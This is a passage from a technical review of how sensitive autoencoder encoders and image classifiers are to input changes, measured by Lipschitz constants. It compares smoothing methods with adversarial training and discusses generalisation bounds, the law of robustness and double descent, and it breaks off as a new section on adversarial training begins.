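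*VOID* (2026), which presents a method for protecting pictures from imitation, reports Lipschitz constants for an autoencoder of the kind used in latent diffusion, without any adversarial training. SRL-VAE reports no such figures. The constant is about 0.8 for the part of the encoder that outputs the posterior's mean and about 6.5 for the part that outputs the variance. The method therefore perturbs pictures to increase the variance, so that random noise overwhelms the latent code.

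The two constants may not be directly comparable, because encoders of this kind usually output the logarithm of the variance, which has different units from the mean. Where the posterior is very narrow, even a large relative change in its variance moves the code only slightly. But the result still matters for testing SRL-VAE, because measuring only the posterior mean would miss the sensitivity of the variance, whereas the Wasserstein distance of Cemgil and colleagues covers both.

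## Can cheaper methods smooth an encoder as well?

Several methods that take less compute than adversarial training make encoders less sensitive, some by a factor of two or more, but there is almost no evidence on whether they match adversarial training on the same encoder. Adversarial training with ten-step PGD adds about ten forward and backward passes to every training step. If adding noise or a penalty had the same effect, the smoothness would not be specific to adversarial training.

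### A stronger prior

One option is to raise the weight $\beta$ on the KL term of the VAE loss, which costs no extra computation. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* proves that the best posterior for a given $\beta$ is

$$q(z \mid x) \propto p(z)\, p(x \mid z)^{1/\beta}.$$

A larger $\beta$ gives the image less influence, so the posterior moves towards the prior. Suppose that input and code are single numbers, the decoder is fixed at $\hat{x} = z$, and the reconstruction term is $(x - z)^2 / 0.02$. The posterior then has mean $x/(1 + 0.01\beta)$ and variance $0.01\beta/(1 + 0.01\beta)$:

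| $\beta$ | Slope of the posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Shift per unit of input, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.7 |

Going from 1 to 10 barely changes the slope but triples the width. Going from 10 to 100 nearly halves the slope, but the mean code then decodes to half the correct value. In images, this error appears as blur.

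Khan and Storkey trained 50 VAEs on MNIST and 50 on Fashion-MNIST, with $\beta$ from 0.01 to 10. The spectral radius of the encoder's pullback metric fell as $\beta$ rose, and reconstructions became overly smooth at high $\beta$. This measure leaves out the width of the posterior, so it misses much of the benefit in the example. It also doesn't correct for the spread of the codes, and a strong prior pulls the posterior means towards zero, so part of the fall could come from smaller codes.

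Their plots of code shift against step size exaggerate the effect of $\beta$, because their attack takes longer steps on more sensitive encoders. For a step size $\delta$ and spectral radius $\lambda$, the code moves by about $\delta\lambda^{3/2}$, so halving the encoder's sensitivity, $\sqrt{\lambda}$, divides this shift by about 8.

The robustness paper measured the Jacobian on MNIST and found that its Frobenius norm fell and the encoder's variance rose as $\beta$ increased. The theoretical argument for the falling Jacobian is weaker than the measurement because it relies on an approximate form of the loss, whose penalty $\frac{\beta}{2}\|J_\mu x\|_2^2$ only limits the response along the direction of the image $x$. With the toy Jacobian $\text{diag}(3, 0.5)$ and $x = (0, 1)$, the penalty is $0.125\beta$ whether the first diagonal entry is 3 or 300.

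### Mixing images

Khan and Storkey propose mixup as a way to get robustness without the blur. They blend two training images into $x_m = \alpha x_i + (1-\alpha) x_j$, blend their codes into $z_m$ with the same weight, and add the penalty

$$\|z_m - E(x_m)\|_2 + \|D(z_m) - x_m\|_2.$$

The left-hand term makes the code move in a straight line at a constant rate as one image fades into the other. Since the endpoints fix the total movement, this removes steep stretches in between. The term directly constrains only the directions from one image to another, and adversarial noise usually points in other directions, but the spectral radius still fell on both datasets.

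The choice of $\alpha$ may help because it keeps much of the training fairly close to real images. Khan and Storkey draw $\alpha$ from a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, so about 41% of the blends are at most a tenth of the way from one image to the other.

They illustrate reconstruction quality with example images but give no scores. They caution that mixup may not fill every hole in the latent space. The decoder term has a drawback for image generation, because it trains the decoder to turn a code halfway between two digits into an overlay of the two.

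### Wider posteriors

A wide posterior protects a VAE even if the encoder's mean stays just as steep. The robustness paper calls a VAE $r$-robust to a perturbation if the new reconstruction is more likely than not to land within distance $r$ of the original one. Its bound on the smallest perturbation that can break this property is

$$R \;\ge\; \frac{\left(\min_i \sigma_i(x)\right)\,\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\|J_\mu(x)\|_F},$$

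up to higher-order terms. Here $p$ is the probability that an unperturbed draw from the posterior decodes to within $r$ of the original reconstruction, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With a smallest standard deviation of 0.1, a Jacobian norm of 2 and $p = 0.975$, the margin is $0.1 \times 1.96 / 2 = 0.098$.

Dividing all codes by 10 divides both $\sigma$ and $J_\mu$ by 10, so an encoder cannot increase its margin just by shrinking its codes. The margin is a first-order approximation, though for a ReLU network it is exact as long as the perturbation stays inside one linear region. It also assumes that the perturbation affects only the posterior mean, which is reasonable because attacks through the standard deviation did much less damage in the paper's tests.

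The paper tested the effect of the variance on MNIST by adding a constant of 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1 to the encoder's standard deviation. As the constant grew, the estimated margin increased and attacks damaged the reconstructions less. The margin can't keep growing, because a very wide posterior scatters the decoded draws and lowers $p$. When $p$ falls to one half, both $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ and the margin are zero.

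In *Variational Autoencoders*, Camuto and Willetts (2022) raised a fixed posterior standard deviation from 1 to 2 on CelebA faces, and the reconstructions lost fine detail and began to look alike.

### Noise on the input

Camuto and Willetts also add Gaussian noise to the training images. The KL term contains $\frac{1}{2}\|\mu(x)\|_2^2$. If the encoder is roughly linear at the scale of the noise, averaging this term over noise of standard deviation $s$ gives

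$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|\mu(x)\|_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}s^2\|J_\mu(x)\|_F^2,$$

so the noise adds a penalty on the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian. They estimated Lipschitz constants for small fully connected VAEs, fixing the posterior's standard deviation at 0.5 in the encoder experiments. This keeps the codes from shrinking, because smaller codes would disappear in the posterior's own noise.

| Data | Encoder, no input noise | Encoder, noise 0.5 | Encoder, noise 1.0 | Decoder, posterior width 0.5 | Decoder, posterior width 1.0 |
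|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional wave | 29.8 | 24.6 | 13.9 | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 850 | 560 | 470 | 1,910 | 1,790 |
| CelebA | 18,000 | 16,000 | 14,000 | 120,000 | 75,000 |

The strongest noise lowered the encoder's estimated Lipschitz constant by 53% on the wave, 45% on CIFAR-10 and 22% on CelebA. Wider posteriors also lowered the decoder's constant, consistent with the earlier argument that decoders become smooth by training on noisy codes. These estimates are upper bounds from LipSDP, so the true constants may have fallen by more or less. The theory shows only that a lower bound on the decoder's constant falls as the posterior widens, which doesn't prove that the constant itself falls. Under attack, the CIFAR-10 models with more noise lost less likelihood on average, but the ranges for different noise levels overlapped.

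These results seem to conflict with those of Irobe and colleagues, whose VAE became more sensitive to noise after training on noisy digits. The reconstruction target could explain the difference. When the VAE has to reproduce the noise, the reconstruction term can outweigh the KL term, which penalises encoding it. If the target is the clean image, both terms push the encoder to ignore the noise.

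### Penalising the Jacobian directly

In the robustness paper, penalising the encoder's Jacobian directly worsened the VAE's generative performance so much that comparisons were difficult. The penalty's use of the Frobenius norm is a likely cause. In the earlier example of an encoder with 1,000 directions of gain 1 and one of gain 10, the squared norm is 1,100, of which 1,000 comes from the directions of gain 1. Those directions probably carry most of the information about the image. By contrast, an adversarial attack on the code mainly penalises the direction of gain 10.

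### Limits built into the network

*Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* caps the Lipschitz constants through the architecture. Before each use, an iterative procedure called Björck orthonormalisation replaces a layer's weight matrix with a nearby one whose singular values all equal 1. The activation function, GroupSort, sorts its inputs within small groups, which never increases the distance between two inputs. Multiplying each of the $L$ layers by $M^{1/L}$ keeps the whole network's constant at or below $M$. With three layers and a cap of 8, each layer is multiplied by 2.

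The cap leads to a guarantee for every possible input. Suppose the decoder has constant $a$, the encoder's mean has constant $b$, and the posterior's standard deviations form a fixed vector $\sigma$. Any perturbation shorter than

$$\frac{1}{b}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{r}{a}\right)^2 - 4\|\sigma\|_2^2}$$

then leaves the reconstruction within $r$ of the original with a probability of at least one half. With the paper's settings of $r = 8$ and $\|\sigma\|_2 = 0.1$, the certified length is 0.22 if both constants are 5 and 0.053 if both are 10.

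This guarantee is modest. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 0.22 spread evenly over the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit changes each pixel by about 2 brightness levels out of 255. The tolerated change in the reconstruction is about 73 levels per pixel (root mean square). Attacks suggested the true margins were larger than the certified ones.

On average, the constrained VAEs had larger margins under attack than a standard VAE. Lower caps on the Lipschitz constant gave larger margins but also lower reconstruction likelihoods. The useful range was about 5 to 10. Below it, reconstruction suffered too much, and above it the models were about as robust as a standard VAE.

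Orthonormalisation also takes a lot of computation in these small networks. Each round on a 512-by-512 weight matrix takes about 270 million multiplications, while passing a batch of 128 images through that layer takes 34 million. Training used 3 rounds at first and 50 in the final phase, which is about 24 and 400 times as many multiplications as that forward pass. Ten-step PGD multiplies the computation in a training step by about 11.

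### Penalties on noisy pairs

The Lipschitz penalty in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* needs only one noisy copy of each training image. The target ratio of code movement to input movement is 0.032, and the loss penalises anything above it. The main results compare networks with and without the penalty, using the same linear classifier on top (accuracies in percent):

| Dataset | Clean accuracy without penalty | With penalty |
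|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.24 | 98.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.97 | 76.31 |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | 73.20 | 65.19 |

On MNIST, the penalty raised the average Euclidean length of the perturbation needed to change the label from 0.91 to 1.79. For a classifier that picks the class of the nearest prototype image, the average rose from 1.57 to 2.93. On CIFAR-10, the prototype classifier's average was 0.194 with and without the penalty, but the penalty still improved accuracy under small PGD attacks.

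The average ratio on MNIST, 0.028, met the target, but it is a poor guide to the worst case. The images have 784 pixels and the codes have 16 numbers, so if the network is close to linear over the distance tested, a change in the worst direction moves the code at least $\sqrt{784/16} = 7$ times as far as a typical random change of the same size. The worst-case ratio is then about 0.2 or more, six times the target.

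Setting the target to zero, which penalises any movement of the code, gave almost the same training curves as a target of 0.032. Part of the effect could therefore come from smaller codes, which the classifier can scale back up. In a preliminary run, the attacker maximised a loss that included the penalty, which made the network look much more robust than it was.

### Spectral normalisation and contrastive learning

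Xu and colleagues give the clearest before-and-after numbers for an encoder, though its input is a robot's recent movements rather than images. They compared a plain VAE with two alternatives on a simulated two-legged walker. The first, spectral normalisation, divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value. The second, contrastive learning, pulls together the codes of movements recorded under the same physical conditions and pushes the others apart.

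| Encoder | Estimated Lipschitz constant | Reward, familiar conditions | Reward, very low joint damping | Reward after a joint failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain VAE | 20.77 | 2,462 | 4,733 | 238 |
| Contrastive learning | 7.84 | 4,884 | 5,342 | 952 |
| Spectral normalisation | 3.26 | 4,384 | 4,646 | 335 |

Xu and colleagues estimate the constant as the largest gradient norm of random projections of the code, taken over recorded movements. Because the code has only three numbers, enough random projections should come close to the true Jacobian norm at each data point, although random directions are a poor way to search an input with thousands of numbers. The estimate covers only the recorded points, and they don't correct it for the spread of the codes.

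The paper states that spectral normalisation limits the encoder's Lipschitz constant to 1, but its own estimate is 3.26. The encoder uses convolutions, and the usual implementation normalises a convolution's kernel as if it were an ordinary matrix. Because each input value enters several overlapping windows, the layer can still stretch a change by a factor of more than 1. With this encoder's kernel sizes and strides, the three convolutions together could stretch a change by a factor of about 7, so spectral normalisation doesn't guarantee a constant of at most 1.

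Spectral normalisation gave the smoothest encoder, cutting the Lipschitz constant more than sixfold, but it did no better than the plain VAE under low damping. Contrastive learning had a larger constant but did better, which Xu and colleagues attribute to how it organises the codes by physical behaviour.

### How they compare

| Method | Measured effect on the encoder | Guarantee | Cost in fidelity | Extra compute per training step |
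|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger $\beta$ | Lower spectral radius and Jacobian norm | First-order margin | Blur | None |
| Mixup | Lower spectral radius | None | No scores published | About one more pass through the autoencoder |
| Input noise | Upper bound 22–53% lower | Only the bound computed after training | No scores published | Almost none |
| Orthonormal layers | Constant capped, usefully at 5 to 10 | Holds for every input | Lower likelihood | High for small networks |
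| Penalty on noisy pairs | Average stretch near the target on MNIST, 2.5 times the target on CIFAR-10 | None | Up to 8 points of clean accuracy | One more encoder pass |
| Spectral normalisation | 84% lower | None for convolutions as usually implemented | Lower reward than contrastive learning in most tests | Typically one round of power iteration |
| Contrastive learning | 62% lower | None | Lower reward than some rivals on one of four robots | Comparing the codes within a batch |

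None of these studies includes an adversarially trained encoder. The prototype paper argues that its penalty takes much less compute than adversarial training, but it cites published TRADES results from a different network. The reductions in these studies are about as large as the fall of at least 47% in CLIP's worst-case code shift after FARE fine-tuning, but the measures and networks differ too much to rank the methods.

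The closest to a direct test on an encoder is an experiment by Cemgil and colleagues on coloured digits, where random perturbations gave far less robustness than adversarial ones under the same training loss. Similar sensitivity doesn't guarantee similar robustness. In Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifiers, gradient regularisation nearly matched adversarial training's Lipschitz constant but reached only half its robust accuracy.

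Larger noise could close some of the gap, but probably not all of it. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If they run from -1 to 1, as in the experiments of Camuto and Willetts, changing every value by 8 brightness levels gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 3.5. An adversary limited to that length can put all of it into the encoder's most sensitive direction, whereas random noise of the same length has a component of only about 0.06 in that direction. The strongest noise in their experiments, with a standard deviation of 1, has a component of about 1 there, but it already hides most of the picture.

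## Does low sensitivity predict good generalisation?

Among ordinary image classifiers that fit their training images almost perfectly, the less sensitive ones usually do better on new images. Theory gives some reason to expect this, but most of the evidence compares trained networks that also differ in size, training or confidence. Nearly all of that evidence concerns the sensitivity of a classifier's output rather than of an encoder's latent code.

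### Bounds that divide sensitivity by the margin

A generalisation bound is an upper limit on a network's test error, computed from its weights and training data. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved one for classifiers that alternate weight matrices $A_1, \dots, A_L$ with simple activation functions such as ReLU. If the $n$ training examples are a random sample, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ every such network satisfies

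$$\text{test error} \;\le\; \hat{\mathcal{R}}_\gamma + \tilde{O}\left(\frac{\|X\|_2 \, R}{\gamma \, n} \ln W + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right)$$

- $\hat{\mathcal{R}}_\gamma$ is the fraction of training examples whose correct class leads every other class by at most $\gamma$. The bound holds for any positive $\gamma$.
- $\|X\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of all squared input lengths. If every input has length $B$, it equals $B\sqrt{n}$, so the term containing it shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$.
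- $W$ is the largest layer width, counting the input as a layer.
- The term with $\delta$ allows for an unlucky sample, and $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithms.
- $R$ is the spectral complexity, which for a ReLU network is, in its simplest form,

$$R = \left(\prod_i \|A_i\|_2\right) \left(\sum_i \left(\frac{\|A_i^\top\|_{2,1}}{\|A_i\|_2}\right)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}$$

The left-hand factor is the product of spectral norms, an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. In the correction factor, $\|A_i^\top\|_{2,1}$ is the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the rows of $A_i$. The bound on the generalisation gap therefore grows with the Lipschitz bound divided by the margin.

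Dividing the Lipschitz constant by the margin $\gamma$ cancels the arbitrary scale of a network's scores, because rescaling the scores multiplies both by the same factor. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) explains that if the bound kept $\gamma$ but dropped the Lipschitz part, scaling up the last layer would push the bound towards zero, giving a near-perfect guarantee to any network that fits its training data. *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (2017), which derives a similar bound by another route, uses the related fact that doubling one weight matrix of a ReLU network and halving another changes neither the function nor the product of norms.

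These bounds are usually empty as numbers, even for a very smooth network. Take a CIFAR-10 classifier with four hidden layers of 512 units and ten outputs, and suppose that the rows of every weight matrix are perpendicular and have length 1. Its Lipschitz constant is then at most 1. But the row lengths add up to 512 in each of the first four layers and to 10 in the last, which gives

$$R = \left(4 \times 512^{2/3} + 10^{2/3}\right)^{3/2} \approx 4{,}200.$$

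With a Lipschitz constant of 1, no margin can exceed $\sqrt{2}$ times the input length. Even if all 50,000 training images had this margin, the complexity term would be about 13, and the factor $\ln W$ would raise it to over 100. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound places no limit on it. The bound is far larger for real networks, because their norms exceed 1 and multiply across layers.

Newer bounds reduce some of these factors. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) replaces a factor of the squared layer width with the number of classes, which is 10 instead of 262,144 in this example. But its bound for ReLU networks still contains the product of the other layers' spectral norms.

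A bound that is far too large could still rank networks correctly. Bartlett and colleagues tested this by training AlexNet, an early image classifier, on CIFAR-10 without regularisation, using either the true labels or random ones, which the network can only memorise. The product of norms correlated closely with the difference between test and training error, but it kept growing after that difference had levelled off. Dividing by the margins removed this growth. The raw margins looked similar for true and random labels, and only the normalised ones showed that random labels were harder to fit.

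The ranking was imperfect. The normalised margins for CIFAR-100 made it look about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels, although a network can learn CIFAR-100 far better than chance.

### The law of robustness

In 2021 Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a different kind of theorem, the law of robustness, about how smooth a network can be if it fits noisy labels. Let $\sigma^2$ be the noise level, meaning the average variance of the label for a given input. No predictor can have an expected squared error below $\sigma^2$ on new data. If a function with $p$ parameters has a training error of $\sigma^2 - \varepsilon$ or less on $n$ examples with $d$ input values each, then up to constants and logarithms

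$$\text{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \varepsilon \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

The theorem assumes isoperimetry, meaning that a smooth function of the data is rarely far from its average. With inputs scaled to a length of about 1, a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ typically deviates by only about $L/\sqrt{d}$. To fit noise, its deviations must correlate with random labels at $n$ points, which happens for one fixed function with probability at most about $\exp(-nd\varepsilon^2/L^2)$. A family with $p$ parameters contains roughly $e^p$ meaningfully different functions, so one of them can be expected to fit the noise only if $p$ is at least about $nd\varepsilon^2/L^2$, which rearranges to the formula.

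CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images ($n$) with 3,072 dimensions each ($d$), so $nd$ is about 154 million. Fitting the labels takes on the order of $n$ parameters, but also keeping the Lipschitz constant near 1 takes on the order of $nd$. With 1.5 million parameters, the constant would have to be about $10\varepsilon$. Photographs vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, so the effective $d$ is probably smaller.

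The law limits how much noise a smooth network of a given size can memorise, which is a reason to expect smooth networks to overfit less. It does not imply that a large network will be smooth or that a smooth network will be accurate.

*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) extends the law to data that concentrate less tightly around their average, under an extra condition on the family's capacity. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) removes the limit on weight size for two-layer networks, but its bound is weaker by one logarithmic factor. Deeper networks still need some limit, because Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with huge weights that break the law. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) also finds that classifiers need about $nd$ parameters to combine low training error with stable predictions. Its generalisation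 bound depends on the Lipschitz constant divided by the average confidence, which is much like dividing by the margin.

### Does the law say anything about robust generalisation?

Robust generalisation means that a low loss on perturbed training inputs carries over to perturbed test inputs. Bubeck and Sellke had left its connection to their law as an open problem, and More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, take it up for squared loss. If an adversary can move an input by a distance $\rho$, a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ changes its prediction by at most $L\rho$. With a clean training loss of $\hat{R}_0$, the loss on perturbed training inputs is therefore at most $(\sqrt{\hat{R}_0} + L\rho)^2$. The loss on perturbed test inputs is at least $\sigma^2$, so

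$$\text{robust gap} \;\ge\; \sigma^2 - \left(\sqrt{\hat{R}_0} + L\rho\right)^2.$$

Suppose the noise level is 0.25 and the clean training loss is 0.01. If $L\rho$ is 0.1, the robust training loss is at most 0.04 and the gap is at least 0.21. If $L\rho$ is 0.4, the bound no longer guarantees a gap. So if a network has memorised noise, enough smoothness guarantees a robust generalisation gap, because the low training loss extends to the perturbed training inputs but not to the test inputs.

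More and colleagues then derive a lower bound on $L$. Over all Lipschitz functions and arbitrary data, the bound grows as $n^{1/d}$, the same rate that *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) found without an adversary. This growth is negligible for images. With $d = 3{,}072$ input values, increasing the number of training images $n$ a thousandfold would raise the bound by 0.2%.

For functions with low robust loss, the limit they derive depends on $\rho$, and they conclude that the required smoothness changes at this local scale. I doubt that this follows, because these functions must also satisfy the stricter limit for $\rho = 0$. A larger $\rho$ weakens the proof's guarantee, but it doesn't show that the functions can be any smoother. The paper contains no experiments, so the law's bearing on robust generalisation is still mostly open.

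### Thousands of fully connected networks

Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) ran the largest experiment on the link between sensitivity and generalisation, in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*. They varied the width, depth, activation function, initial weights, optimiser, learning rate and batch size of fully connected networks, and kept those that fitted their training data. This left 2,160 networks with 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 2,097 with at least 99.9% on CIFAR-100. They also used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. At 100% training accuracy, the generalisation gap equals the test error, so a network couldn't get a small gap by failing to learn.

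The measure was the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the class probabilities, averaged over test images. It describes the response to small random noise, not to adversarial perturbations. On all four datasets, networks with a lower norm had smaller generalisation gaps. The number of parameters was a poor guide, since the best CIFAR-10 network had around 10,000 times as many as the smallest one that could fit the training data. The number of times ReLU units switched on or off as an image shifted sideways was also a poor guide when comparing networks of different sizes, because larger networks have more units.

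Sensitivity depended strongly on where it was measured. In an MNIST network with 100% training accuracy, the Jacobian norm along an ellipse through three training digits of different classes dropped sharply near each digit and rose in between, where the images were blends of digits. It stayed uniform along ellipses placed at random in the input space. Units also switched less often near training digits, and this count doesn't depend on the softmax, so the function itself was flatter there. Averaging sensitivity over random inputs would miss this, and measuring it only at training images would exaggerate how smooth the network is elsewhere.

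They also trained pairs of CIFAR-10 networks that differed in one setting:

- true or random labels
- with or without shifted copies of the images (data augmentation)
- ReLU or a saturating activation function
- small batches or the full dataset at each step

In each comparison, the setting with the smaller generalisation gap generally had the lower Jacobian norm. This is better evidence than a correlation across very different networks, but the experiment varied the labels or the training method rather than sensitivity itself. Training on shifted copies, for instance, teaches a network that position doesn't matter, which could both improve its accuracy and reduce its sensitivity.

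Confidence may explain part of the correlation. A confident network has a small Jacobian norm even if its scores change steeply with the input, because the softmax is nearly flat at high confidence. Networks tend to be more confident on images they classify correctly, which links the norm to accuracy regardless of smoothness. Novak and colleagues found that the Jacobian of the raw scores predicted test performance less well. The test images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones, presumably because the network was confident in its wrong answers.

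### Random noise and the test loss

Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, extended the comparison to convolutional networks. They added Gaussian noise to each input and measured the variance of the resulting change in the raw class scores, averaged over the classes. They trained a range of architectures on part of CIFAR-10, each in several widths, and averaged the results over ten runs. The logarithm of this sensitivity had a correlation of 0.97 with the logarithm of the test loss.

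For four standard networks trained on CIFAR-10, the correlations were lower and depended on where they measured:

| Measure | Correlation with test loss |
|---|---|
| Noise, raw scores | 0.648 |
| Jacobian norm, raw scores | 0.414 |
| Noise, probabilities | 0.381 |
| Jacobian norm, probabilities | 0.116 |

The measure at the bottom is the one Novak and colleagues preferred, and the order of raw scores and probabilities is also reversed. The results probably differ because Novak and colleagues compared gaps in accuracy, whereas Forouzesh and colleagues compared the cross-entropy loss, which depends heavily on the scale of the scores because it penalises confident mistakes. As Forouzesh and colleagues point out, dividing all scores by $\alpha$ divides the loss by roughly $\alpha$ and the sensitivity by $\alpha^2$, but leaves accuracy unchanged. Two networks with identical predictions but different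 score scales would therefore fall on the predicted line between sensitivity and loss.

Their definition averages the changes over all class scores before taking the variance, so it measures only the shift common to all scores. If noise raises one score by 1 and lowers another by 1, the average change is zero. The softmax ignores this common shift. Subtracting the mean score from every score would make this sensitivity zero without changing any probability. The sensitivity therefore cannot itself cause a high or low test loss, and must be a proxy for something else, most likely the overall size of the weights.

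Their theory fits this reading. The test loss has a bias part, a part due to noise in the labels, and a variance part, which measures how much predictions differ between training runs. They assume that bias and label noise are negligible. If the weights behave like independent random numbers with mean zero, the same weight sizes determine both how far the outputs vary between runs and how strongly the outputs react to input noise. For an untrained network with standard normal weights, $M$ layers of $H$ units, $D$ inputs, $K$ outputs and input noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the sensitivity is

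$$S = \frac{D}{K} \left(\frac{H}{2}\right)^M \sigma^2.$$

A network with four layers of 500 units and one with five layers of 165 have almost the same value of $(H/2)^M$, about 3.9 billion, where $H$ is the layer width and $M$ the number of layers. After training, they also had matching sensitivity and test loss. Sensitivity before training also predicted test loss after training, provided that the initial weights were standard normal and training used no regularisation. Batch normalisation, dropout and max-pooling lowered both sensitivity and loss, and a small regression task on house prices showed the same pattern. Forouzesh and colleagues warn that the link weakens when training examples are few or mislabelled, and that correlation doesn't establish causation.

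### Width and double descent

Double descent is a pattern in which test error falls, rises to a peak and falls again as a network grows. The peak is near the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which the network fits all its training labels. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* tested whether sensitivity follows the same curve. Its experiments used convolutional networks and ResNet18s, trained without regularisation on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with up to 20% of the training labels randomly changed. The networks' width multiplier ranged from 1 to 64.

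Its "empirical Lipschitz constant" is the root-mean-square spectral norm of the Jacobian of the scores at the training images, so it measures sensitivity in the worst direction, but only within an infinitely small neighbourhood of each image. This constant rose with width up to the threshold and then fell, as the test error did. With 20% wrong labels on CIFAR-10, the threshold was at a width multiplier of 14 for the convolutional networks and 5 for the ResNets. The product of layer norms also peaked near the threshold, and Vision Transformers showed the same pattern.

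The training curves suggest why. Networks well below the threshold stopped improving early, and their Lipschitz constant levelled off. Those near it could fit every label only after long training, and their constant rose throughout. The largest networks fitted the labels quickly, their weights stayed closer to their starting values, and their constant rose only slowly afterwards. A function has to change abruptly to give one image a wrong label while similar images keep the right one. A wide network seems able to do this while changing the function less elsewhere, as one would expect from the law of robustness.

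The paper also connects this to flat loss landscapes. If $W_1$ is the matrix of the first layer, $x$ the input and $g$ the gradient of an output with respect to the first layer's result, then the gradient with respect to the input is $W_1^\top g$ and the gradient with respect to $W_1$ is $g x^\top$. It follows that

$$\|\nabla_x f\|_2 \;\le\; \frac{\|W_1\|_2}{\|x\|_2} \, \|\nabla_{W_1} f\|_F.$$

Low sensitivity to the weights therefore limits sensitivity to the input, but only for a given size of the first layer.

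Gupta and colleagues repeated part of this comparison with ten widths each of three architectures. They kept weight decay and selected the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, so their networks differ from the unregularised ones above. Their upper bound, again a product over the layers, did not decrease meaningfully with size. For the lower bound, they sampled 100 noisy copies of each test image and took the largest gradient of any difference between two class scores. This lower bound fell as robust accuracy rose for the ResNets and the fully connected networks, but not for the small convolutional networks. Since the wider networks also had lower clean error, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of sensitivity from that of size.

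### Correlation or cause?

| Study | What differs between networks | Sensitivity measured on | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartlett and colleagues | True or random labels, training time | Product of layer norms | Test error minus training error |
| Novak and colleagues | Size, activation, optimiser and others | Probabilities, average direction | Generalisation gap |
| Forouzesh and colleagues | Architecture, width, initial weights, regularisation | Scores, random noise | Test loss |
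| *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* | Width, label noise | Scores, worst direction | Test error |
| Gupta and colleagues | Width | Score differences, worst direction | Robust accuracy |

None of these studies changes sensitivity while holding everything else fixed. Width is the most obvious confounder, but it's unlikely to be the whole explanation, because its effect reverses between studies while higher sensitivity still goes with worse performance. In the fully connected networks of Forouzesh and colleagues, which had large initial weights, the widest four-layer network had the highest sensitivity and the highest loss. In the double-descent experiments, wider networks beyond the interpolation threshold had lower sensitivity and lower error.

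Wrong labels make a network steeper, because it has to memorise exceptions, and they raise its test error even where the steepness does no harm. Training time also distorts comparisons. The Lipschitz bound can keep rising long after the test error has settled, and Luo derives unbounded growth of this bound near convergence. Networks trained for different lengths of time could therefore differ greatly in sensitivity but not in generalisation.

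Experiments that change sensitivity directly give mixed results. Rescaling a classifier's scores changes their raw sensitivity but not its accuracy, so raw sensitivity can't be what determines accuracy, though sensitivity relative to the margin could be. Gradient penalties are a fairer test, but they also change how well the network fits its training data. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, gradient regularisation made the CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet classifiers much smoother but less accurate on test images. The double-descent paper cites earlier work in which limiting the Lipschitz constant did improve performance. I think excessive sensitivity is a good warning sign of memorised noise, but reducing it further doesn't reliably improve accuracy.

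### What carries over to an encoder

All of these measurements concern a classifier's output, and a smooth output is weak evidence that the latent code is smooth. A smooth encoder is stronger evidence that the output is smooth. If a linear classifier takes the code as input, the Lipschitz constant of its scores is at most the encoder's constant multiplied by the spectral norm of the classifier's weights. A smoother encoder therefore lowers this limit, provided that the classifier's weights don't grow and its margins don't shrink in response.

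The few experiments that changed an encoder's sensitivity directly don't show better accuracy on new images. The Lipschitz penalty on noisy pairs lowered clean test accuracy on two of three datasets and barely changed it on the third, MNIST. The smooth encoders of Cemgil and colleagues left average clean accuracy on CelebA almost unchanged. These experiments measured test accuracy, not the generalisation gap. None of the studies discussed here compares encoder sensitivity with a generalisation gap across many autoencoders, as Novak and colleagues did for classifiers.

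An autoencoder generalises if it reconstructs new images as well as training images. The law of robustness doesn't apply directly to this, because its proof requires labels that remain uncertain once the input is known. In plain reconstruction the target is the input itself, so there is no noise to memorise. Training an autoencoder to reconstruct clean images from copies with added random noise leaves some uncertainty about the target, but usually little if the noise is weak.

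Smoothness could still help an autoencoder handle a new image if a similar training image lies close enough, but the distances between images make this doubtful for pixel-level smoothness. Two 256 by 256 photographs whose values typically differ by a quarter of the full range are about 111 apart in Euclidean distance. That is eight times the length of the largest perturbation that changes each value by at most 8 brightness levels, so smoothness within that budget covers little of the distance between the photographs.

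## Why does adversarial training often lower accuracy while smoothing the model?

If smoothness made networks generalise better, adversarially trained image classifiers should beat ordinary ones on clean test images, but they almost never do. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 adversarially trained classifiers with ordinary networks. The fairest comparison covers the 90 models for which someone had published the accuracy of exactly the same architecture after ordinary training (accuracies in percent, gaps in percentage points):

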